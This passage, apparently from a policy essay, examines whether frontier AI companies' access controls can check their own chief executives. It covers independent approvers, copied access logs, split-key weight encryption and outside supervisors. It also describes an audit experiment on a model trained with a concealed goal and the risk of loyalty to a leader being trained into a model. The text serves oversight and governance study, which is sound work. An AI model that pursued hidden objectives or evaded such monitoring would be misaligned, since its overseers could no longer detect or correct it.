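The controls also apply to models, not people. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text, in which companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent the models from breaking into systems "in unintended ways". The internal team and the auditor then check whether the controls are "operating as intended", so an exemption of the chief executive from monitoring would pass if the company intended it.

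The board committee is the most useful check on leaders because the internal team and the auditors report to it directly. If a chief executive had an auditor's finding removed from a management summary, it would still be in the committee's copy. How much this helps depends on who elects the directors. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so he can vote out the members of even a formally independent committee.

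Nobody can enforce the accord. The task force that agreed the dates has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), and Trump has called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies may also set the standards. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chair, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Such a body could be stricter than any single company, but its members would have little reason to start with rules for their own chief executives.

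### Evaluators inside the company

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same first step. An evaluator who works in the building every day is much more likely to hear about a private exception than one who reads a report every few months.

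The terms for such evaluators are not settled. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support them, including who funds them, what access they need and how to protect their independence. Those details will largely determine whether the evaluators can check a leader. An ordinary employee presumably cannot see who has asked for the weights, which accounts the monitoring skips or what the chief executive types into a model without safeguards. Evaluators with employee-level access could therefore learn a great deal about the models but almost nothing about what the company's leaders do.

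Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that governments require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of its risk reports. It also recommends requiring protection against threats "from both outside and inside the company", but leaves open whether "inside" includes the company's top leaders.

Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the evaluators with bank supervisors. A bank cannot cut off its supervisors' pay, and they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, then act themselves, for example by freezing a product. The companies have promised their evaluators a desk and access, but none of these protections or powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who can stop anything. OpenAI's safety committee is a partial exception because it can halt a release,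 but its members are part of OpenAI's own governance.

| Check | Who picks the outsider | What the outsider may see | What the outsider can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| State reporting laws | The state; its officials receive the reports | What the developer reports | Nothing directly; the state can sue afterwards |
| EU code | The EU; its AI Office receives the reports | How the developer uses the model and secures it | Sale in the EU, through the Commission |
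| Financial audit | The audit committee | The accounts and the controls that affect them | Nothing, but the auditor can refuse to approve the accounts |
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Nothing |
| Embedded evaluators | Not settled | Roughly what an employee sees | Nothing promised |

### Proposals that would reach further

The most direct proposal is to give one of the required approvals to someone the chief executive cannot dismiss. In the worked example at the start, this cut the chance of an improper approval from 57% to 10%. The approver could work for Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's foundation, and software could enforce the rule. A company can encrypt its stored weights with a key split into two shares and give one share to the outside approver, so that even an engineer with full control of the storage system cannot decrypt them alone. But servers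 have to decrypt the weights to run a model, so the split key protects stored copies better than running ones.

Copying the access logs to a board committee or an outside body would stop a leader from deleting the evidence, though it would not prevent the misuse itself. How useful this is depends on how quickly somebody reads the logs. In the earlier example of a capped connection, copying a model takes about 44 hours, so a person who read the logs every morning could raise the alarm before the model was fully copied. A committee that met every three months would learn of it six or seven weeks late on average. The daily reader would need a short list of requests by senior leaders, requests made on their instructions, and changes to the monitoring.

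Another proposal is to let only the board remove the head of security. EU banking law already bars a bank from removing its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. The proposed rule would also have to cover pay, budget and reporting lines, because a chief executive who cannot fire somebody can still make the job impossible. It assumes that the board would be willing to side with the head of security.

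Applying the same usage rules to staff as to customers would remove the usual way to get a model without safeguards. OpenAI reportedly already applies its main misuse classifiers to both. Safety researchers need models that will answer dangerous questions, so a company would have to allow some exceptions. It could tie each one to a named project with an end date, and a chief executive would seldom have a project that qualified.

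Approval rules do little against a loyalty to a company's leader that is trained into a model before anyone approves it. To find one, outsiders would have to audit the model itself. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. A real plotter would probably hide a loyalty better than the researchers hid their goal, and real auditors would not know that there was anything to find. The result suggests that an auditor who can only send questions to a finished model is unlikely to catch a careful leader.

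Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person's name on every consequential decision. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected beforehand, who decided, whether anybody could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Only the supervisor would see the names of objectors, so that a junior person could refuse without being punished for it. If a leader asked to open the weights, the record would name the leader, whereas the approval rules now name only an engineer.

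The proposed supervisor would be a team inside each company, paid from a fund that all participating companies contribute to. Somebody who does not report to the chief executive would have the power to stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment. To constrain a leader's private access, the list would need a fourth entry covering anyone who opens the weights or uses an unguarded model. The authors admit that a contract can fail when it matters most, because a company facing a costly stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere, and they expect that durable supervision will need a statute. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

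A much smaller proposal for now is that each company publish a map of who holds each power, who can override it and who must be told about the override. A company could do this by itself, without slowing any research. The map would settle most of the questions that the published policies leave open, and a refusal to publish one would also be informative.

Delaney and colleagues propose more detailed reports on internal use, including a section on insiders that companies would give to regulators in confidence. A company would report who qualifies for each type of access, roughly how many people have it, how many can use models with reduced safety filters, and whether it logs every interaction. It would have to explain anything it left out. The guide defines insiders as "employees or contractors with privileged access", which covers a chief executive on the payroll but may not cover a founder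 who is only a director.

Totals could also hide a leader's access. For example, a report that 40 people can use an unfiltered model does not show whether the chief executive is one of them. A regulator could solve this by also asking whether any founder, director or senior executive has each type of access. The guide's evidence on motive, such as background checks and the number of staff flagged for concern, is also of little use for assessing a chief executive, because the people who do the flagging report to the chief executive.

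The table applies the six questions for a binding control to each of the main proposals, assuming a company adopts the proposal as its supporters describe it.

| Question | Copied logs | Approver the executive cannot dismiss | Security head whom only the board can remove | Supervisor with a stop | Internal-use reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are leaders covered? | Yes, if the company logs every account | Yes | Only if the security rules cover them | Yes, for three kinds of company decision | Employees and contractors |
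| Can a leader act alone? | Yes, but on the record | No | Not where security must approve | Not on the listed actions | Yes |
| Who grants exceptions? | Whoever does so now | The approver | The head of security | The supervisor | Whoever does so now |
| Who can dismiss the enforcer? | Nobody at the company, if an outside body reads them | The outside body | The board | The independent body | The regulator's own superiors |
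| Who can change the rule? | The company, unless a contract or law fixes it | The same | The board | The parties to the contract | The company, until a regulator requires it |
| Would outsiders find out? | Yes | Yes, if anyone asks for approval | Only if the head or the board tells them | Yes | Only what the company reports |

An independent approver is most effective at checking the chief executive's own requests but wouldn't notice an engineer who already has access to the weights. Logs would record that engineer's access. A company that adopted both checks, and committed to them in a contract with a body outside its control, would come close to binding its chief executive to its access controls.

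### What outside checks cost

Each outsider with access to the weights is another person a thief or foreign state could bribe or threaten. Suppose each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance of being compromised in a year. If 500 employees already have access, adding ten outside evaluators raises the chance of at least one compromise from 39.4% to 40.0%. If only ten employees have access, adding ten evaluators doubles the chance from 1% to 2%. Outside access therefore adds the least risk at the companies with the weakest security. An outside approver who can refuse a request but cannot open the weights adds much less risk, because an attacker who corrupted the approver would still need somebody inside the company.

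Outsiders are also slower in an emergency. If a single independent approver is reachable 95% of the time, one urgent request in 20 has to wait. With three approvers, any of whom can approve a request alone, all three are unreachable for only one request in 8,000. But if each refuses nine in ten improper requests, the chance that an improper request succeeds rises from 10% to 27%. A better solution is to let the engineers on duty lock the weights, or move them within the company's own systems, without asking anyone, and to require an outsider's approval only for copies that leave those systems. A leader who invoked a false emergency could then restrict access to the weights but could not take a copy out without that approval.

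A supervisor who can stop work can be wrong, and one the company cannot dismiss has less reason to be careful. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest rules on the evidence a stop requires and how long it may last, a fast right of appeal, and a waiting period between working for the supervisor and working for the company. They would also record the supervisor's decisions not to act. They cite the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A timid supervisor could be worse than none if directors became less vigilant because they were relying on it.

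The most serious risk is that a government could capture the outside check, because heads of state might also misuse a powerful model. The US task force answers to the president, and its chair also oversees the country's intelligence agencies. If the government chose the outsiders, it could learn through them what a company's unreleased models can do. It could also press them to approve a transfer that the chief executive had refused, which would remove the executive's check on the government.

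Companies could limit the damage a government could do by controlling an outsider if they gave outsiders the power to refuse access and to report, but never to grant access alone. The government could not then use the position to take a model, but it could still withhold approvals until the company did what it wanted. The contract would therefore need a way to replace an outsider who blocked legitimate work, and the decision to replace one could not be left to either the chief executive or the government.
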